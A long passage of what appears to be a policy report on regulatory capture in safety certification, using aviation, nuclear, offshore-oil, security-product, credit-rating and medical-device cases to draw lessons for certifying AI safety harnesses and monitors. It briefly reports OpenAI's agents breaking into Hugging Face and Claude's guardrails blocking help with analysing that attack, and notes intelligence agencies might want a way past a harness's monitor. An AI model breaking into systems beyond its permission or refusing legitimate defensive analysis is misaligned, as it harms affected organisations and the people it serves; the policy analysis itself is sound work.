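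However, only 1,814 of 7,147 employees responded, so the true share of critics could be anywhere from about 11%, if all nonrespondents were content with delegation, to about 86%, if all were unhappy with it. The survey also took place after the crashes, when staff had good reason to look for faults. The accompanying interviews and focus groups produced similar complaints but didn't measure how common they were.

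### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

A law Congress passed in December 2020 made it illegal to put undue pressure on representatives or to give them work that conflicts with their certification duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The law also required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must now approve each new representative a manufacturer selects, although it can let one work for up to 30 days while it decides.

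Other provisions addressed the MCAS failures. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their aircraft, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating a decision about a critical system.

The U.S. Code's amendment notes show that the 2020 law also struck out an earlier instruction from Congress. In October 2018, just before the first crash, Congress had told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved procedures, with some exceptions. The instruction came too late to affect the MAX's certification, but it shows that an agency may depend on industry because legislators asked it to.

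Boeing still chooses and pays the representatives. Gujarat's reform stopped factories from choosing or paying their auditors, whereas Congress only gave the FAA a veto over Boeing's choices. Congress may have had little alternative, because few people outside Boeing know its aircraft well enough to do the job.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA responded by capping MAX production. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency later sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Fines of that size are unlikely to change much at a company that made nearly $20 billion in gross profit in 2018.

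The FAA had delegated to Boeing the task of issuing the final certificate that declares each finished aircraft safe to fly. It took this task back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its wider authority to act on the agency's behalf. That September it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) then announced that Boeing could issue all of them from July 20, 2026, because the two sets of inspections had produced comparable findings over eight months.

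Taking turns was a sensible test, like the alternating bank examinations that exposed lenient state supervisors in the US. It was better than the FAA's 2023 plan to restore Boeing's authority. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the plan had no objective criteria and relied on just three inspections for the 787, according to View from the Wing.

But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and it may be less careful now that the comparison is over. The test also checked only whether each aircraft matched its approved design. A MAX built exactly to that design would have passed in 2018 with the dangerous version of MCAS. The equivalent for AI would be a developer confirming that it had installed the approved version of a harness, which would not show whether that version works.

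### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament interviewed more than 1,100 people. In 2012 it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

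The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, approved reactors' safety measures and inspected the plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency's officials often knew less about the plants than the companies did, and many expected to move to other posts in the ministry. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to provide an independent check.

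The parliamentary commission found that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power. The regulator knew TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US required its plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident, but Japan's regulator, which knew of them, did not pass them on to TEPCO.

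The most revealing episode came during an earlier review of long power failures, when the Nuclear Safety Commission told the power companies that they did not need to plan for one and then asked them to write the justification. A shortage of staff might explain why a regulator would use a company's analysis, but not why it would decide the answer before asking for that analysis.

The companies lobbied, through their trade federation, against rules that might have forced them to modify existing plants. But the regulators had their own reason to agree, because admitting that old plants needed new protection would mean admitting that their earlier approvals had been inadequate, and opponents could use that in court. Both sides wanted to believe the plants were already safe. Much of this would count as capture only under Wei and colleagues' broader definition.

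In the English version of the report, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that this excused the individuals who had made bad decisions. The objection seems right, especially since American regulators made similar mistakes with Boeing and offshore oil.

### The agency that collected the oil money

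The US Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income, approved drilling plans and inspected rigs. Offshore drilling brought the government billions of dollars a year. In April 2010 a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing 11 workers. The presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded in 2011 that the agency had a built-in incentive to promote drilling from its creation.

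The agency had also fallen behind the industry technically. Its budget shrank in the 1990s as companies moved into much deeper water, and by 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. It often adopted standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbying group. From the early 1990s it considered requiring companies to adopt safety management programmes, but the industry resisted, and the programmes stayed voluntary until after the spill.

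These weaknesses affected BP's well. Before leaving the site, BP's crew ran a pressure test to check that the well was sealed, and misread the result. The agency had no rule requiring such a test and no guidance on how to interpret one. BP had also asked to put a cement plug unusually deep in the well, and an official approved the request within 90 minutes.

Some of the agency's safety inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts, and one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Many people remember the agency for a more sensational but less relevant scandal. In 2008 investigators reported that staff at its Denver office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had sexual relationships with company employees. Those staff sold oil and gas for the government and had nothing to do with rig safety.

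### After promotion and regulation were split

Both governments responded by separating the safety regulator from the officials who promoted the industry. Japan went further in 2012, when it created the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economics ministry, with its own commissioners, and restricted the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority could apply new standards to old reactors, which its predecessor had not done. Most of Japan's reactors stayed shut for years while the authority reviewed them, and in 2024 it refused to let one restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

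The US moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the rest into a bureau for leasing and a bureau for safety. All three still answered to the Secretary of the Interior. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's reorganization had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019 the bureau relaxed some of the well-safety rules it introduced after the spill.

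Political support, as well as the completeness of the split, may explain why separation worked better in Japan than in the United States. Japanese voters had turned against nuclear power, so a strict regulator had public support. Offshore drilling remained popular with many American politicians, and the 2019 changes followed the election of a president who had promised to expand it. A fully independent safety bureau might have resisted the changes for longer, but it would still have depended on Congress for money.

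After a complete split, however, the safety agency has reason to be too slow, because it gets the blame for accidents and little credit for electricity. Japan's authority took about nine years to reject that reactor, though some of the delay was the owner's fault for submitting altered and faulty data.

Ending an agency's duty to promote an industry isn't enough to make it independent of that industry. Congress ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, two decades before the agency certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but FAA managers still relied on Boeing's engineers. An AI agency with no duty to promote AI would depend on developers in the same way if only the developers understood their harnesses well enough to test them.

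### Disasters and uneventful approvals

Three of these histories begin with a disaster, so they are poor evidence of how often dependence on industry causes one. Suppose 90 of 100 safety agencies rely heavily on company experts, and every agency has the same 5% chance of a disaster. We would expect about five disasters, four or five of them at agencies that relied on company experts. Investigators would find that reliance in those cases and might well blame it, even though it made no difference in this example.

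Delegation also has successes, which don't prompt inquiries. US airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018, and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification of the aircraft. This is good evidence that the FAA was at most weakly captured. But the figure excludes everyone who died in the two MAX crashes, because the aircraft were flown by foreign airlines, which relied on an American certificate.

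Inquiries can also mistake poor funding for capture. An agency with 24 engineers will miss things at Boeing even if all of them are independent. More money would help that agency, but it would do little for one whose managers overrule their engineers. The two problems can also be connected, since an industry that wants weak oversight may lobby to keep the agency's budget small. Calling this capture would require evidence of the lobbying as well as the small budget.

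Warnings written before a disaster are more convincing than explanations written afterwards, because the writers didn't yet know what would happen. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported weaknesses in the FAA's delegation programme in 2011 and again in 2015. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its staff warned that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly. But the unions had an interest in protecting government jobs, and we rarely hear about similar warnings that turned out to be wrong.

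Investigators have read Boeing's emails about the MAX, but nobody has examined the records of an aircraft that never crashed as carefully. We therefore don't know how often company representatives elsewhere kept similar worries from the FAA without anything going wrong. An AI agency could find out how often this happens in its own approvals by investigating a random sample of the uneventful ones each year as thoroughly as it would a failure.

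## Private certifiers and the testing of security products

The FAA let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. Governments can also rely on separate testing companies, as they have for decades with firewalls, smart cards and encryption software. These products are probably the most like an AI safety harness of anything governments already certify. They are mostly software, they change often, and the people who depend on them can rarely tell whether they work.

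### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products, and NSA (2023) counts 31 nations that use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) both spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones. It also runs the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees the US scheme. An evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor writes a Security Target, a document that describes the product and the protection it is supposed to give.
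2. A sponsor hires an accredited commercial laboratory. The sponsor can be a government agency or an industry group, but NIAP explained in 2000 that it is often the product's developer.
3. The laboratory tests the product. According to CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?*, the vendor can fix problems as the laboratory finds them.
4. NIAP checks the laboratory's work and, if satisfied, issues a certificate.

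Clients pay for the testing, and a government check follows. The laboratories are open about serving vendors. The testing company atsec reported in *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) that its "vendor customers" wanted faster evaluations and that it did too. This preference is common and isn't evidence of leniency, but a laboratory that holds it has little reason to spend an extra month looking for flaws.

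The Security Target gives vendors another advantage, because a product can pass easily if the vendor claims little in the document. The maker of a harness for an invoice agent could describe the harness's output filter in detail and leave out its permission system. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* recommends that sponsors who lack the expertise to write the document get help from evaluation laboratories' consultants. If the same laboratory then tested the product, it would be judging the product against a document its own consultants had helped write.

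NIAP has some control over the laboratories. Each laboratory must complete an evaluation under NIAP's oversight every year, and NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* describes how NIAP assigns points for problems it finds in their work. But reviewing a laboratory's evidence is a weaker check than repeating the measurements, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Buyers can't make up for this. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a critic named Shapiro argued that customers should be able to confirm an evaluation's results themselves, which would require access to the evidence behind it, including source code. Without that access, he thought, nobody would learn whether evaluations were any good. He said the evidence so far suggested they were a waste of time and money, though he would be happy to see evidence to the contrary. Certified and uncertified products would be hard to compare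 fairly, because vendors mostly certify what they sell to governments, and attackers probably try harder to break those products.

### The queue for FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and creates keys. Federal agencies need validated modules to protect sensitive information. Vendors hire an accredited laboratory to test their modules, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a Canadian agency review the laboratory's report. According to NIST's *Modules in Process List*, the laboratory must pay NIST a fee before the review begins.

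FIPS 140 validation used to take 6 to 12 months, according to eSecurity Planet's *The U.S. Is Falling Behind on Encryption Standards*. NIST began accepting submissions under a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the government's part of the process alone reached 728 days under the new version in May 2024, while the wait under the old version stayed at about 400 days. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certificate can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

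NIST has tried to shorten the wait. It introduced a faster interim validation in 2024 and has been working on automating reviews. Rivers (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Feedback on Plans to Automate Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that NIST sought public comment on the automation plan in January 2026. Writing for a company that sells modules, Archer (2026) credited NIST with a year of work on the backlog in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. NIST's list of modules in process still had about 200 entries in September 2026, according to the daily count in sec-certs' *Modules In Process*.

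The queue seems to result from a new standard and too few reviewers. There is no sign that established vendors caused it, but they benefit from it. A validated module stays on the active list for five years, so a newcomer that waits 728 days loses the equivalent of 40% of that time to rivals who are already selling.

The cost should weigh more on small vendors, as fixed approval costs generally do, but these figures don't separate small vendors from large ones. A small company can also avoid much of the expense by building its product around a module that another company has already had validated. That would work less well for AI harnesses, because their safety depends on the model they surround.

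A slow process also leaves people using old versions. A certificate covers the version the laboratory tested, and UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides, warns that later versions may need retesting. If a vendor repairs a flaw and the repair needs a full review, its customers must choose between an approved module with a known flaw and a repaired one without approval. A harness updated every week would go through 104 versions in 728 days. An AI agency would need to decide in advance which changes developers could make without asking, and developers would want it to allow many.

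### A standard with a hidden weakness

Testing laboratories take the standard as given, so an honest laboratory can certify an unsafe product if the standard is flawed. This happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST standardized in 2006.

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. Computers usually make them with a generator that starts from a secret number and produces a long series of bits that look random. Dual_EC_DRBG used two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. With a secret number *s*, each round of the generator had two steps:

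- It calculated *sQ* and released most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output.
- It calculated *sP* and used that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

This is safe if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But whoever chose the points could have picked a number *d* first and set *P* = *dQ*. That person could see some output, work out *sQ*, and calculate

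*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which gives the next secret number and therefore everything the generator will produce afterwards, including other people's keys. The generator held back 16 bits of the coordinate, so an eavesdropper would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

The NSA supplied *P* and *Q*. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes separate assessments by outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created such a trapdoor, but believed that NIST had acted in good faith. The evidence for a trapdoor is circumstantial, since nobody has published *d*, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme to put vulnerabilities into commercial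 encryption and influence standards.

NIST had several chances to stop it. The NSA first contributed the method to an industry standards committee that included NIST, and NIST based its own standard on the committee's work. In 2005 researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor. The committee and NIST responded by letting vendors generate their own points, but they still recommended the NSA's suspect points, and vendors had to include those to get the method validated under the FIPS 140 certification programme.

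In 2006, researchers showed that the random-number generator's output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified it. NIST could have reduced the bias by discarding more bits. That would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because each discarded bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try. The NSA said no change was necessary, and NIST accepted this. When the security writer Bruce Schneier raised the problem publicly in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret number.

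NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, so they concentrated on the other methods in the standard. They also said that the Defense Department was already using the elliptic-curve method, and that they had asked whether it had a trapdoor when they should have asked whether to standardize a method that could have one. An AI agency could make the same mistake with a monitor that only its developer can inspect.

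More than 50 validated modules contained Dual_EC_DRBG. Many of their users may never have switched it on, although some versions of a widely sold encryption library used it by default. In 2013, days after the first reports about the NSA's programme, NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly, hold public competitions where appropriate and bring in academics to review difficult questions. The committee also said that NIST should be able to reject the NSA's advice, and should seek changes to its legal duty to consult the agency wherever that duty hindered its work. Felten also wanted standards that nobody could secretly undermine. For instance, NIST could have generated *P* and *Q* at random in a public ceremony. NIST told the reviewers that it would now name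 the NSA as a contributor to any standard the agency had helped with. NIST (2015) gives its full response to the recommendations.

Regulatory capture usually means capture by an industry, but it seems reasonable to treat this case as capture by another part of government, since NIST's job was to protect information and the NSA appears to have used a standard to undermine that protection. An official might argue that secret access to foreign communications served the public. Felten argued that the suspected trapdoor also made everyone who used the standard more vulnerable to criminals and foreign spies.

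Banning the NSA from the process would have had a drawback, because its advice had strengthened two earlier standards. An AI agency would probably also want help from intelligence agencies, which know a lot about attackers. But those agencies might want a way past a harness's monitor, or access to its logs.

### Credit ratings before and after 2008

The seller of a bond normally chooses and pays the agency that rates it. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), from a Senate hearing on the financial crisis, compared this to a team paying the referee. US regulations made the ratings more valuable. The amount of capital a bank had to hold depended partly on the ratings of its investments. Some pension funds could not own anything rated below investment grade, so sellers needed at least that rating to sell to them.

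In the years before the financial crisis, banks combined thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the repayments, known as mortgage-backed securities. The claims that were paid first usually got the top rating, AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* puts the value of the mortgage-backed securities that Moody's rated between 2000 and 2007 at $4.7 trillion. By April 2010, the rating agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007.

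Some of this was honest error. Risky kinds of mortgage had spread quickly, and the agencies had little data on how borrowers would cope when house prices fell. They might have made similar mistakes if investors had been paying them. But the emails that Levin's subcommittee obtained are hard to explain as honest error. An S&P analyst complained of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Another analyst expected a UBS product to do badly, after a UBS banker refused to cooperate with the analysts. S&P and Moody's gave AAA ratings to its top four layers, then downgraded the product six months later.

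The agencies also left old ratings in place after learning that their methods were too generous. In July 2006, S&P adopted a stricter model that required 40% more protection against losses for subprime securities rated BBB. It did not re-examine the securities it had already rated, and Levin thought the agency wanted to avoid downgrades that would anger the sellers and investors. A certifier of AI harnesses would face the same temptation to leave old certifications in place whenever researchers discovered a new kind of attack.

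Levin was making a case against the agencies and presumably picked the most damaging emails. Moody's also told one bank in writing that its analysis did not depend on fees. Still, the Republican Tom Coburn joined Levin in releasing the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' final report in 2011, which listed inflated ratings among the causes of the crisis. The subcommittee's evidence fits both the model in which sellers shop for ratings and Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings became less accurate as competition grew.

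In May 2010 the Senate passed a proposal by Al Franken to have a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rather than the sellers of these complex products, choose the agency that gave each product its first rating. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, the board would choose at random, and rating agencies and investment firms would hold most of its seats. The proposal might therefore have moved the pressure from the agencies to the board.

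The board was never created. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Reg Reform Conferees Favor Credit Rating Agencies By Striking Franken Amendment* reported that House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a study, and called this a major victory for the rating agencies. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the SEC had two years to complete the study. It then had to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", though it could choose an alternative that served the public better. Congress set no deadline for this second step.

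The SEC's staff wrote the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and the commissioners expressed no view on it. The report compared three options and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended holding a roundtable, which the SEC did in May 2013. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argued in *The SEC's Credit Ratings Roundtable* that every way of paying for ratings creates some conflict of interest. This is true but does not show that the conflicts are equally bad. The industry did not have to defeat the idea of an assignment system outright, because Congress had left the SEC free not to create one, and the SEC did not.

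The SEC now examines every registered agency each year, but it may not regulate the substance of their ratings or their methods. It says that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves (SEC, 2025). Insurers use ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold, and more and more of these ratings are private, so the public can't see them. Small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Insurers have an obvious reason to prefer generous ratings, and outsiders can't compare private ones with later defaults, though this doesn't prove that the ratings are inflated.

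One SEC rule for credit rating agencies would be difficult to apply to certifiers of frontier AI. An agency may not rate a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year, although the SEC can grant exemptions. To keep every client below 10%, an agency needs at least 11 of them. There may not be 11 frontier developers, so a certifier that worked only for them could break the rule even if it worked for them all.

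### The breast implants that nobody tested

In 2010 it emerged that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, which was cheaper and more dangerous than the medical kind. Its implants carried a European safety mark. Manufacturers of such devices get the mark through a notified body, a certifier authorized by an EU country. They can choose any notified body qualified for the work, and they pay it themselves. PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland.

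Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland maintained its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it was never supposed to check the implants. The implant maker, PIP, had also committed fraud, and a court convicted its founder. An inspector who sees only what a dishonest company shows him may find nothing wrong. Patients who saw the safety mark would not have known how little it covered.

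PIP went bankrupt and could not pay damages, so AP reported that the women turned to the certifier. The courts took more than a decade to settle what it owed them:

- In 2013 a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable, and in 2015 an appeals court cleared it, which meant that hundreds of women would have to return their compensation.
- In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices, study business records or arrive unannounced. But they had to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the rules.
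- In 2018 France's highest court ordered a retrial of the 2015 case. Hielard and Taix (2018) reported that it cited an obligation of vigilance.
- In February 2021 an appeals court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, or about €40 million in total.

The 2021 judges relied on an obvious mismatch between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Anyone who compared PIP's invoices with its production records could have seen it.

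Other appeals courts reached very different conclusions that year, as TÜV Rheinland notes in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, France's highest court ruled in 2024 that the certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that might have exposed the defect.

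The EU also tightened its rules, with a regulation adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021. It required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their devices. National authorities and EU experts would jointly assess the notified bodies. Manufacturers could still choose and pay their certifier, but they could no longer apply to two at once for the same approval and had to disclose earlier refusals, which made it harder to keep trying certifiers until one agreed. Fewer certifiers qualified under the stricter rules. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because there were too few certifiers to review the devices in time.

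### Who could check, and who paid for mistakes

| | Security products | Dual_EC_DRBG | Mortgage securities | PIP implants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the certifier or method | The vendor | NIST, on the NSA's advice | The bank selling them | PIP |
| Who paid | Usually the vendor | Taxpayers | The bank | PIP |
| Who could check the result | The government scheme, mainly from the laboratory's evidence | Outside cryptographers, who could show only that a trapdoor was possible | The agencies, using their newer models | The certifier, with purchase records or a test of the gel |
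| Who bore the loss from a mistake | Users of the product | Users of the encryption | Investors, then taxpayers | Patients, then partly the certifier |

Payment by clients cannot fully explain these failures, because no vendor was paying NIST to choose Dual_EC_DRBG. In all three cases, someone could have found the problem using existing information. Cryptographers had published a warning, S&P had a stricter model, and PIP's own records were inconsistent. But the cryptographers had no power over the standard, S&P had a financial reason not to re-examine its ratings, and TÜV Rheinland did not think checking PIP's records was its job. An AI agency could avoid some of these failures by requiring certifiers to answer outside criticism in writing, retest old approvals when their methods improve, and compare a developer's reports with its raw records.

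Making certifiers liable would give them a stronger reason to look for problems. Before the financial crisis, US rating agencies had little to fear from investors. When an investor sued over the collapse of the UBS product it had bought, S&P and Moody's dropped out of the case because the law did not allow private suits against them, even for reckless ratings. Government lawsuits were more successful, and S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion to settle them. Proposals to give AI verifiers legal immunity would weaken that incentive.

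But liability has limits even when courts enforce it. The French women waited more than ten years, and the certifier they sued was large and solvent. A small AI certifier with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether the harness it approved causes $30 million of damage or $3 billion.

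## Interviews, lobbying records and public comments on AI policy

No AI certifier has operated long enough for investigators to examine its record as they examined the FAA's or the rating agencies'. The evidence about AI comes from an earlier stage, in which companies, officials and campaigners are still arguing over what the rules should be. Some people accuse the leading AI companies of promoting safety rules to burden their rivals, while others accuse the industry of trying to keep rules weak or avoid them.

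### The case against the leading labs

The best-known person accusing the labs of regulatory capture is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts how his complaint developed. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal for a nominally self-regulating body that would test and approve models before release. He said the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were behind it. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

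In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead. In a post that Townhall (2026) quotes at length and endorses, he argued that the two companies have a duopoly on the most advanced AI and can slow down without anyone's permission. If they agreed to slow down only in return for their preferred regulation, he would see it as another attempt at regulatory capture. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime.

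The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains how the labs might profit from an agreed slowdown. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a slowdown would let them spend less without being overtaken. Amodei also wants a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies can discuss safety. The article compares this to the cartels the US government encouraged in the 1930s.

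The magazine also worries that rules could drive out open models, which anyone can download and run. Losing them could reduce safety as well as competition. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used an open Chinese model to analyse the attack because Claude's guardrails prevented it from helping. Academics had a similar concern about President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the order could have "huge repercussions" for open-source AI and open science.

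All of this could be true even if the people who warn about AI are sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists had moral reasons for supporting bans on alcohol sales, while bootleggers profited from the bans by selling alcohol illegally. R Street casts safety advocates as the Baptists and the largest AI companies as the bootleggers.

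Sacks and R Street disagree about how concentrated the AI market is. Sacks describes a duopoly. If he is right, two companies could slow frontier AI development by themselves. R Street cites research in which the lead alternated between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. In that kind of market, a company that slowed down alone would soon lose its place, but it would also have more reason to want rules that held back its competitors.

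### The labs' replies

Anthropic replied to Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups are among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. It also pointed to California's SB 53, which it had supported and whose main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, when it proposed licences for the most capable models but said smaller companies and open-source projects should be exempt.

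These exemptions are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the labs want paperwork only they can afford. They are weaker evidence where open models are concerned, because a developer that had published its model could not comply with a rule to monitor how people use it or to shut it down after an accident, however much money the developer had.

When people suggest that labs simply slow down, Amodei answers that regulation also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. But we can't tell from a lab's request for such regulation whether it fears an accident or only wants profit. Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion a year while racing. Each would earn $9 billion if both slowed down, but a lab that slowed down alone would earn $4 billion. A lab that feared an accident would ask for a rule that bound both. If slowing down together instead saved so much money that each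 lab earned $11 billion, a lab that cared only about profit would ask for the same rule.

The details of what a lab supports are more informative. Amodei wants outside evaluators permanently inside the labs, which would be an odd request from a company that only wanted to burden others. Critics reply that the likely evaluators are too close to Anthropic, so the value of this evidence depends on who the evaluators are.

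Sacks also has a different objection to approval. In November 2026 he predicted that Democrats, who had just won Congress, would use approval to build a "surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). That would be political control rather than capture by industry. An agency could suffer from both, but one that did whatever Democrats wanted would not serve Anthropic's interests very reliably.

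### The case that industry keeps rules weak

Birhane and colleagues collected 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of what they classify as capture. Many involved attempts to shape the debate, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Violations and contentious readings of existing laws were also common.

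The study is better evidence about the industry's arguments than about their effect. News coverage of a negotiation will naturally include companies' objections to the rules, and some of those objections may be right.

The AI Now Institute thinks concern about catastrophic risks has helped the industry by bringing companies and governments closer together. Most of the resulting safety efforts were voluntary and led by industry. For example, the US AI Safety Institute worked on testing with Scale AI, a company that sells services to AI developers. Sacks and AI Now are both suspicious of the labs' interest in safety, but Sacks expects it to lead to an oppressive regulator, while AI Now expects hardly any regulation.

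A company might support a modest law to head off a stricter one, then later ask for that law to cover its competitors. R Street also acknowledges that companies expecting costly regulation have a defensive reason to get involved before someone else writes it.

### Why AI might be easy to capture

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few authors have examined the problem in detail. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) picks out three of Metcalf's reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The public broadly supports safety regulation, but Metcalf urges caution about it.

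All three conditions could produce lax rules as easily as barriers to entry. A developer that knows more than its regulator can exaggerate a danger that only it can control, or play down one that would be expensive to fix. Metcalf's reasons therefore support both accusations, and we can't tell from them which kind of capture to expect.

Dickinson's example is a 2018 California privacy law. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative that would have let voters impose strong privacy rules. To prevent this, legislators rushed through their own version, partly using lobbyists' wording. Dickinson says the result favoured the industry over what voters wanted. The state's assessment expected small companies to bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

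The law was weaker than it might have been and still gave large companies an advantage. But Dickinson acknowledges that it meaningfully expanded users' rights, which sounds like weak capture at most. He nevertheless concludes that the realistic choice is between the status quo and whatever Google might want. His example doesn't support that conclusion, because Google would presumably have preferred no law.

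As an alternative, R Street proposes private governance, in which companies that set rules for AI compete for customers' trust, and it cites credit-rating agencies as a model. The agencies' record before 2008 counts against this model, although R Street could reply that government rules had made investors depend on ratings.

### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

The best baseline for judging these accusations is the set of interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024. They spoke to experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the US, and approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. These were the channels of influence that came up most often:

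| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Dinners and private meetings with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Supporting researchers who need a company's computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
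| Status | 7 | Officials who want to be near a "cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. A $20 million approval would add only 2% to that cost. This argument is fair for frontier models, but not for a start-up that sells a safety harness for somebody else's model.

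Most of the experts did not think US policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry already had. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate continues.

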